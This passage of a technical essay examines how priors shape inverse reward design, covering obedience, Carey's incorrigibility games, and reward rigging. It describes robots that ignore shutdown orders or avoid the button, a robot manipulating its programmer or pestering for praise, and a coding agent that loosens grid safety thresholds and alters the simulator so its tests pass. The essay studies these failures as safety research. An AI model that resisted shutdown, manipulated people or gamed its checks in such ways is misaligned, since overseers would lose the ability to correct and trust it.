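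A prior that excludes the true weights is sometimes harmless. If it limits weights to between −9 and 9, it excludes Alice's −10 for lava, but a robot that settles on −9 will usually take the same routes as one that uses −10. A prior that allows only positive weights is much worse. The more often Alice avoids lava, the closer the posterior for the lava weight moves to zero, and even at zero the robot still drives through lava on the map from the first section.

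A more subtle problem arises when every feature is on the list but the true reward combines them in a way the model can't represent. Suppose Alice doesn't mind dry grass or wet dirt, but each cell of wet grass costs her 4 units because the robot tears it up. The agent considers only linear rewards with one weight for grass and one for wetness. It watches her choose many times between pairs of cells, with all six pairs of the four kinds of ground equally common and β = 1. The best linear fit gives grass and wetness a weight of about −1.22 each:

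| Choice | How often Alice takes the first | What the best linear reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dry dirt or dry grass | 50% | 77% |
| Dry grass or wet grass | 98% | 77% |
| Dry dirt or wet grass | 98% | 92% |

On dry days, the robot will take a detour that lowers Alice's reward by 1 unit to avoid a cell of grass she doesn't mind. On wet days, it will cross a cell of wet grass rather than take a detour that lowers her reward by 3 units, although she would want the detour. Further choices of the same kind only make its estimate of −1.22 more certain.

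Mindermann and colleagues' linear-only agent became confident but performed badly for this reason. The true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features. When the researchers included quadratic rewards in the prior, the agent did well, even though the questions still offered only linear rewards. IRD uses only the behaviour that a proxy produces, so a simple proxy can provide evidence about a complicated true reward, as long as the prior includes that reward.

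### Orders and shutdown

A person may not be able to overrule a robot that has a bad prior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's reward. If its model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that maximises the posterior mean reward does better on average than one that always obeys. If the prior gives the true reward some probability, the posterior mean converges to the true reward, and the robot eventually disobeys only mistaken orders.

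They then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right list and still outperformed a robot that always obeys. When features were missing, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that too many features are far better than too few. This is good evidence about obedience, but their robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, which has no prior. Adding features to a uniform prior also changes the prior over the weights of the existing ones, as the duplicate sensors example showed.

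The prior can make a robot disobedient even when no feature is missing. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the posterior mean may refuse a person's first order, even if some reward weights would make that order the best one. A robot using the maximum likelihood estimate, with a generous limit on the size of the weights, always follows such a first order.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results don't justify relying on the robot's uncertainty for safety, because a shutdown button is meant for cases where the robot's model is wrong. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which value applies. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it always takes the risky action. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and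 the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the game's average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person orders.

Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a large reward for continuing and ignores the order. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. Suppose the reward function is correct, but one robot in ten has a prior that assigns zero probability to the −50 case. No order or warning can raise that probability, so the robot also takes the risky action every time, and the loss is again 2.5 on average.

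If engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the average value becomes positive again, at 0.9, because the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, the average becomes negative again. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that the robot has no incentive to avoid, even when its prior is wrong. His games show how such failures can happen, but he assumes the 10% error rate and the size of the loss.

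### Noticing that no reward fits

An engineer can't list every reward, but she could reserve some probability for "none of these". That hypothesis needs its own likelihood, and the simplest option is to assume that Alice picks at random. If the listed rewards predict Alice's choices worse than random guessing would, the probability of "none of these" rises.

This wouldn't catch the error about wet grass. The best linear reward is wrong, but it predicts her choices better than chance. After 50 choices, the evidence would typically favour it over the reserved hypothesis by more than 5,000 to 1.

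*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β for a similar purpose. In its example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot's features don't include height above the table. Most methods fix β, so the robot has to explain the pushes with the features it has. In this paper, the robot infers β together with the weights. If β is low under every reward the robot can represent, it treats the pushes as poorly explained by its features and learns little from them.

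Their method transfers to IRD only if the engineer fixes the scale of the weights, because otherwise a low β looks the same as small weights. In the wet-grass example, the linear reward that fits best also predicts Alice's average level of inconsistency exactly, so the error is visible only in particular kinds of choice. If Alice chose 50 times between dry dirt and dry grass, the linear reward would predict dirt about 39 times, but she would choose it about 25 times. An engineer who checked each kind of choice separately would notice this gap, which is more than four standard deviations.

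A single proxy is not enough for any of these tests, because the proxy's own weights usually explain it well. Adding features reduces the chance that the true reward is missing, but it also makes a missing reward harder to detect. According to Bobu and colleagues, some reward in a larger set can explain almost any input, so it takes many varied inputs to find one that no reward in the set can explain.

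Milli and colleagues tested a different check. Suppose Alice can order one of three routes that differ only in whether they cross zero, two or four cells of grass. If she orders the middle one, a grass weight can't explain her choice, because no weight makes that route better than both others. Their robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it infers a reward from that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order under that reward. If the share it would have followed is well below one, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the unmodified one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

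Carey describes a case that this check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one. The person orders the good action every time, the robot predicts these orders perfectly, and after the trial period it does the bad one forever.

### Rewards that invite manipulation

Widening the prior's support can also include rewards that make it worthwhile to manipulate people. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). A robot is unsure whether to produce cake or death and will produce whichever its programmer says. Death is easier to produce, so the robot tries to trick her into saying "death".

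A robot that follows Bayes' rule perfectly may still try to influence what the programmer says, even though this looks like a faulty way of learning. Armstrong points out that the behaviour is optimal under a compound reward, in which death is good if she says "death" and cake is good if she says "cake". The robot may behave this way if its prior gives enough probability to such a reward.

Some compound rewards are reasonable, so banning them all wouldn't work. For example, people want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. A patient may want an operation only if she consents to it, which gives a robot surgeon a reason to talk her into consenting.

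Rohin Shah, a co-author of Active IRD, replied that a robot that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior has no reason to rig its learning relative to that prior. He agreed that a bad prior or a bad rule for updating it could still lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong acknowledged that the two were partly talking about different things. His objection concerns what the prior allows the robot to learn, while Shah was addressing how it learns.

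*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes two safeguards. A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't push it towards a reward the agent prefers, and uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts outside its control. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse need not hold. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* warns that without such safeguards, an agent may choose actions that are certain to be worse under every reward it might be learning.

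In ordinary IRD, Alice writes her proxy before the robot acts, so the robot can't influence it. Active IRD weakens this protection if the robot also acts between questions. Even with a fixed proxy, the robot may infer a reward that encourages manipulation. Suppose one feature counts how often Alice says "well done", and in training she said it exactly when the robot did good work. Like the two sensors, praise and good work always agreed, so the prior determines how to divide the weight between them. If it puts much of the weight on praise, a robot that can pester Alice into saying "well done" will do so.

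### Keeping a region of weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that starts with a region of possible weight vectors, rather than a probability distribution over them, and cuts it down by asking the designer which of two trajectories she prefers. If trajectories A and B have feature counts φ_A and φ_B and she prefers A, then w·(φ_A − φ_B) ≥ 0, and the algorithm discards all weights that violate this. It chooses each question so that the cut passes through the centre of the remaining region, which removes a large part of it whichever answer she gives. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the acceptable error.

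The trajectories are hypothetical, so the algorithm can ask Alice whether she would rather have the robot cross one cell of lava or ten of grass, even if no training map contains lava. This avoids the limit Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged, provided that lava is one of the listed features and Alice can judge a situation she has never seen.

The method still needs something like a prior, because the starting region determines which rewards are possible. By default, Shi and Knox use a cube with only positive weights and rely on the engineer to define each feature so that more of it is better. If she counts lava cells without reversing the sign, the algorithm can never learn that Alice dislikes lava. They recommend a cube from −1 to 1 when negative weights are needed. An engineer who wants a single reward must also pick a point from the final region, and the answers don't determine which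 one.

Shi and Knox report no experiments. Their method tolerates mistakes less well than Bayes' rule does. With ten features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, it might need around a hundred questions, ignoring constant factors. If Alice answers each one correctly 99% of the time, there is a 63% chance that she gets at least one wrong, and a single wrong answer permanently removes her true weights from the region. The harm is often small, because people mostly make mistakes when two options are nearly tied, and the cut then passes close to the true weights. But the algorithm can't detect the mistake, because every new question cuts through the remaining region, so either answer is consistent with the earlier ones.

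## How the prior reaches the agent's behaviour

Once the agent has a posterior, it needs a rule for choosing a plan when the rewards it considers possible rank the plans differently. With the same prior, the robot can go round the lava under one rule and cross it under another.

### Planning with the average

The simplest rule is to maximise expected reward. For a linear reward, the expected reward of a route ξ is

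E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

so the agent behaves as if it were certain of the posterior mean weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject this rule in the appendix to their NIPS paper because it throws away the uncertainty that IRD was meant to provide. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for an agent that minimises average regret. The best plan's reward differs from one candidate to the next, but it doesn't depend on what the agent does, so it can't affect the choice.

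Unless the prior links the lava weight to the weights of other terrain, the average lava weight stays at its prior mean, which is 0 for any prior that is symmetric about zero and has a finite mean. The lava route on the map from the first section is then worth 1.2 and the grass route 0.8, so the robot drives into the lava, whether the prior runs from −0.1 to 0.1 or from −1,000 to 1,000.

The Cauchy prior is an exception because it has no mean. The average of any number of Cauchy draws varies as much as a single draw. If the prior's scale is 1, a robot that estimated the lava weight by averaging samples would take the grass route in about 46% of runs, however many samples it used.

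### Planning for the worst draw

The 2017 experiment used the cautious rule from the first section instead, which scores each route by its worst reward under N draws from the posterior, w₁, …, w_N:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

On the same map, the lava route scores 1.2 plus three times the lowest sampled lava weight. The robot avoids it if any draw is below −0.13, which has a 99.7% chance of happening with 10 draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact prior hardly matters here because going round scores only 0.4 less before the lava term is counted.

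It matters more when the detour is expensive. For priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the worst lava weight among the draws is, on average:

| Prior | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.42 | −1.70 | −1.73 |
| Gaussian | −1.54 | −2.51 | −3.24 |
| Laplace | −1.58 | −3.18 | −4.80 |

A uniform prior with this standard deviation has no values below −1.73, so extra draws soon make no difference. The Gaussian and Laplace priors have no such limit, so the robot becomes more cautious as the number of draws increases. Suppose the robot can cross one cell of lava to avoid a detour that would lower its reward by 2. Under the Gaussian prior, it takes the detour in 21% of runs with 10 draws and in 90% with 100, but under the uniform prior it never does. An engineer who picks the number of draws to save computing time is therefore also deciding how much risk the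 robot takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report how many draws their robots used.

On average, a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the posterior lies below the worst of N draws. The engineer could instead choose the fraction directly. One common rule, conditional value at risk, averages the reward over a chosen fraction of the posterior, such as the worst 10%. For one cell of lava, the worst 10% averages −1.56 under the uniform prior, −1.75 under the Gaussian and −1.85 under the Laplace. With the fraction fixed, more draws make the estimate more accurate without making the robot more cautious. The 2017 appendix cites this rule among the alternatives left to future work.

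### One draw for the route, or one for each step

Scoring a whole route by its worst draw can lead to odd choices. Suppose the robot has only two draws. In one, lava is worth −2 and swamp +1, and in the other, lava is worth +1 and swamp −2. A route over one cell of each scores −1 under both draws. A route over one lava cell alone scores −2 in the worst case, so the rule prefers the route that crosses both unfamiliar terrains.

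Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a variant that takes the minimum separately at each step:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the robot's state at step t. The route over lava and swamp now scores −4, and the route over lava alone scores −2. This variant is more pessimistic, since no single set of weights may be as bad as the combination it guards against. It is also easier to compute. Each state simply receives its worst sampled reward, and the agent plans as usual, whereas the rule for whole routes needs a special method based on linear programming.

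In a preliminary comparison on Lavaland, the per-step version was substantially more robust than the whole-route version. The researchers suggest this is because they had only a limited number of draws. Under the whole-route rule, a single draw has to contain a bad value for every kind of terrain, whereas the per-step rule can take the bad value for lava from one draw and the bad value for swamp from another.

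The gap between the two rules also depends on the prior. If lava and swamp have independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1, the sum of their weights has a standard deviation of 1.41. With 100 draws, the whole-route rule gives one lava cell plus one swamp cell a total of about −3.5 on average, while the per-step rule gives −5.0. If the prior made the two weights identical, both rules would give −5.0.

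### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same amount to the reward of every route never changes which route has the highest average. It can change which has the best worst case if the amount differs between draws. In the yard, every route reached the target once, so the proxy gave no information about the target weight. Suppose the robot has two draws, one with a target weight of 5 and a lava weight of −2, and the other with a target weight of 0 and a lava weight of 1. It can cross one cell of lava or take a detour that costs 1:

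| Route | First draw | Second draw | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

The robot crosses the lava, although the target weight should not affect its choice. In the draw where lava is bad, the target is also worth a lot, so that draw is not the worst case. Without the target, the lava route's worst score is −2 and the detour's is −1, so the robot takes the detour.

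The cautious rule therefore has to compare each route's reward with the reward of something else under the same weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three such reference points:

| Reference point | Effect |
|---|---|
| The initial state | If the draws disagree strongly, the robot tries to stay where it is |
| The average feature counts that the proxy produced in training | The robot tries to reproduce what it would have seen in training |
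| The logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all routes | The robot looks for a route that compares well with the others under every draw |

The training counts worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. The training counts also work well with the distinction between informed and uninformed weights. If a route differs from the training behaviour only in ways the proxy provided evidence about, the uninformed weights cancel, so the prior on them can't make the robot avoid that route.

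An agent could also compare each route with the best one available under the same weights, and choose the route with the smallest worst-case regret. Lazzati and Metelli note that this requires limits on the rewards, because otherwise every plan's worst-case regret is infinite, and that it is generally hard to compute. Suppose the draws for the lava weight run from −R to R, where R is more than 0.13. On the original map, crossing the lava leaves the robot 3R − 0.4 worse off than taking the grass route if the weight is −R, while taking the grass route leaves it 3R + 0.4 worse off than crossing if the weight is R. A robot that minimises its worst-case regret therefore crosses the lava, as it does when it plans with the average. The logarithmic reference point leads to the same choice here, since it is a smoothed version of the best route's reward. The robot takes the grass route if it measures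 reward from the initial state or the training counts. Under a symmetric prior, caution therefore keeps the robot out of the lava only if it measures reward from a suitable reference point.

### What caution costs

A robot that avoids lava because lava's reward weight is uncertain will also avoid anything else with an uncertain weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

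Suppose that nine in ten unfamiliar terrains are harmless, driving across the tenth loses Alice 10 units of reward, and a detour around any of them loses her 2. Driving across every time loses 1 on average, which is less than the detour. A robot that planned with the average under the correct prior would give each new terrain a weight of −1 and rightly drive across. Caution becomes worthwhile if the prior may be wrong, or if Alice would accept a lower average reward to avoid a rare disaster. If the tenth terrain lost her 100, the average loss from driving across would be 10, and planning with the correct average would also lead to the detour.

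### Comparing plans under several priors

An engineer who can't justify one prior can run the inference under several and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Comparing only the posteriors can mislead, because a small difference between them can change the behaviour and a large one may not. Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1 and means of −0.1 and −0.2 overlap by 96%. On the lava map, the break-even weight of −0.13 lies between the two means, so an agent that plans with the mean weight crosses the lava under one prior and the grass under the other. A narrow Gaussian and a wide uniform prior, both centred on zero, are very different but lead the agent to take the same route.

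It is more useful to compare the plans, and then to work out how much each plan would lose if another prior were correct. For the lava map:

| Prior mean of the lava weight | Better route on average | Expected loss from crossing lava | Expected loss from crossing grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lava | 0 | 0.4 |
| −1 | grass | 2.6 | 0 |
| −5 | grass | 14.6 | 0 |

If the engineer considers all three priors reasonable, she can choose the grass route without deciding between them. It loses at most 0.4, while the lava route could lose 14.6.

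This test need not take much computation. Most of the computation in IRD goes into finding the behaviour that each possible proxy would produce, which doesn't depend on the prior. The engineer can reuse the draws from one posterior by weighting each by the new prior's density divided by the old prior's. Reweighting fails if the new prior gives high probability to reward weights that the old one rarely or never produced. For instance, draws from a uniform prior between −1.73 and 1.73 can't include a lava weight of −10.

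No published study of inference from proxy rewards, including IRD, appears to have varied the shape of the prior and measured the effect on the agent's plans. Mindermann and colleagues' method would allow such a test, since it requires only that the agent has a prior and can approximate the posterior. Their comparison of linear and quadratic rewards came close, but it changed which rewards were possible. Choi and Kim compared uniform and Gaussian priors, but for learning from demonstrations instead of a proxy reward.

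Theory can't replace the experiment. Skalse and Abate point out that an inference method can fail their worst-case test and still recover a good reward for most true rewards. How often it would recover one in practice depends on how likely the bad cases are under the prior.

### Letting part of the prior be anything

A handful of alternative priors may miss the one that would change the plan. Statisticians have a more systematic approach, robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. One of its standard tools is ε-contamination. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, consider all priors of the form

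π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here π₀ is the prior the engineer wrote down, ε is how much of it she thinks could be wrong, and q is the contamination, which may be any distribution in some class. She computes the highest and lowest values a result can take as q varies. If the range is small, she needn't worry about errors of size ε in the prior.

Suppose the lava weight lies between −1 and 1, has a prior mean of 0, and is independent of the other weights under the prior. If 10% of its prior could be replaced with any distribution on that range, the mean could fall to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 or rise to 0.1. Evidence about dirt and grass can't narrow this range of means, however strong it is, because its likelihood doesn't depend on the lava weight.

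To see whether this changes the plan, the engineer puts the extreme values into the comparison between routes. With a mean of −0.1, the lava route is worth 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, still more than the grass route's 0.8. The plan changes only if ε exceeds 13.3%. More generally, suppose one plan leads by a margin m but crosses k more cells of an unfamiliar terrain, whose weight has a prior mean of zero and lies between −B and B. The smallest contamination that can reverse the choice is

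ε = m / (kB)

With Mindermann and colleagues' limits of ±9, this is only 1.5%. Few engineers could claim to know their prior that precisely.

The answer also depends on which contaminations the engineer allows. Berger and Berliner consider arbitrary contaminations and classes that contain only single-peaked distributions. Sivaganesan and Berger derive the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities for single-peaked contaminations, with and without requiring symmetry. If the lava prior is uniform and must stay single-peaked around zero, 10% contamination can move the mean by only 0.05. If the contamination must also be symmetric about zero, it can't move the mean. The plan then looks perfectly robust, but only because the engineer has assumed that errors in either direction are equally likely, as in Armstrong's symmetry argument.

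The limit of 0.1 applies only when she contaminates the lava weight's own prior. If she contaminates the joint prior over all the weights, the contamination can link lava to the weights that the proxy does inform. Bayes' rule then changes its share from ε to

ε m_q / [(1 − ε) m₀ + ε m_q]

where m₀ and m_q are the probabilities that π₀ and q gave to the observed proxy. If m₀ is 0.1 and m_q is 0.9, a 10% contamination grows to 50%, and the mean lava weight can fall to −0.5. More evidence can make this worse. When the likelihood averaged over π₀ is only a hundredth of its peak, a contamination concentrated at the peak ends up with 92% of the posterior. An engineer who allows arbitrary joint contaminations will therefore find that almost any conclusion about lava is possible.

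Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, gives examples with 10% contamination that keeps the prior single-peaked. In one, the prior for an unknown quantity has mean 0 and variance 2, and a measurement of it has an error variance of 1. If the measurement is 1, the posterior probability of the usual 95% range varies only between 94.5% and 95.1%. If the measurement is 3, which is less likely under the prior, the probability varies between 86.1% and 96.3%. In another example, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test, and the probability that her true score is above 100 stays between 89% and 91%. These results are reassuring about quantities that are measured directly. Alice's robot has direct data on dirt and grass but not on lava.

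Berger and Berliner also study selecting a prior from the class by choosing the one that makes the data most probable. This works for some questions, but it can't select a prior for the lava weight alone, since every such prior makes Alice's proxy equally probable.

Contamination affects the cautious planner differently from one that plans with the average. Suppose the prior on the lava weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so the worst of 100 draws is usually about −0.25. If 1% of the prior moves to −1, the mean changes by only 0.01, but at least one of the 100 draws has a 63% chance of being −1, which would make the worst case about four times as bad. An engineer should therefore test the tails of her prior if she uses the cautious rule, and its mean if she plans with the average.

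### A prior under which a proxy can't be safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about proxies, and much of it depends on the prior. The paper considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that depends only on outcomes, where an outcome is a complete record of what happens. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

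The paper's main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, with values between −1 and 1. It doesn't specify the distribution's shape. It also assumes that the true rewards are independent of which outcomes, or probability distributions over outcomes, the agent can bring about. Let V be a safety threshold, the average true reward below which the paper calls performance catastrophic. To reach it, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

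(1/p) × D(V ‖ μ + σ/2)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. Under these assumptions, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a single outcome's true reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities, and it is large when safe outcomes are rare. If the agent can seldom bring about any particular outcome, 1/p is large, so the designer has to identify many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be unavailable.

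The size of the bound depends heavily on the prior. In the paper's simplest model, every outcome is worth 1 if safe and 0 otherwise, and the bound becomes D(V ‖ q)/p, where q is the probability that an outcome is safe. With q = 0.001, V = 0.5 and p = one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits (half a megabyte), which a designer could easily supply.

The paper's illustration is far larger, at millions or billions of terabytes, because it supposes that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. But the designer only needs to identify some safe outcome, which takes log₂(1/q) bits by the paper's formula. This comes to a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe. A prior that makes safe outcomes this rare is not absurd, since almost every conceivable terabyte of records would be noise. However, most of the illustration's size then comes from the prior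 rather than from the theorem about proxies.

Independence between outcomes matters even more. It means learning how Alice feels about one route tells the agent nothing about a nearly identical one. IRD with linear rewards assumes almost the opposite, that a few weights determine the reward of every route. If Alice could state four weights to 20 bits each, 80 bits would describe her reward almost exactly, however many routes there were. A larger message wouldn't solve Alice's problem, which is that she forgets lava.

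The paper acknowledges that ruling out generalisation is a limitation, and proves a second theorem for outcomes that fall into groups. Rewards are the same within a group and independent between groups, and p becomes the probability that the agent can reach any outcome in a group. The paper argues that p may stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be available or unavailable together. If a group instead had a million outcomes, each independently available with probability one in a million, the agent could reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and 1/p would fall from a million to 1.6. Similar outcomes probably share obstacles, but the paper doesn't estimate how many.

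The prior must also link the designer's wishes to the way the world works. The theorem is useful only if an agent that acts without knowledge does much better than one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. The paper's justification is that an untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one with a random goal might rearrange the world. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the independence assumptions. If the true reward were unrelated to which behaviour leads to which outcome, acting at random would be no better on average than pursuing an arbitrary goal, and no threshold would satisfy the theorem's conditions.

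Cautious planning alone doesn't avoid the theorem. A route's worst reward over several draws is still a fixed score for each outcome, so it counts as a proxy in the paper's sense, as does the posterior mean reward. Neither adds information about what Alice wants. The theorem assumes that the proxy doesn't depend on the agent's environment once the true reward is given, so it doesn't cover a score that does, such as one that uses the logarithmic reference point.

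The remedy the paper analyses is to limit how hard the agent optimises. The agent chooses its behaviour at random, with probabilities that maximise λ times the expected proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from a baseline. The baseline spreads probability evenly over the behaviours that look best before the agent learns anything. As λ grows, the agent approaches full optimisation. The paper proves that for any positive limit on the number of bits, some proxy within the limit, combined with some value of λ, does better than the baseline, provided the baseline behaviours sometimes differ in true reward. It doesn't show how to find either the proxy or the value of λ.

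This remedy relies on the baseline being harmless. On the lava map, a baseline that picks each route half the time already drives into the lava in half of all runs. With Alice's proxy, λ = 1 raises this to 60% and λ = 10 to 98%.
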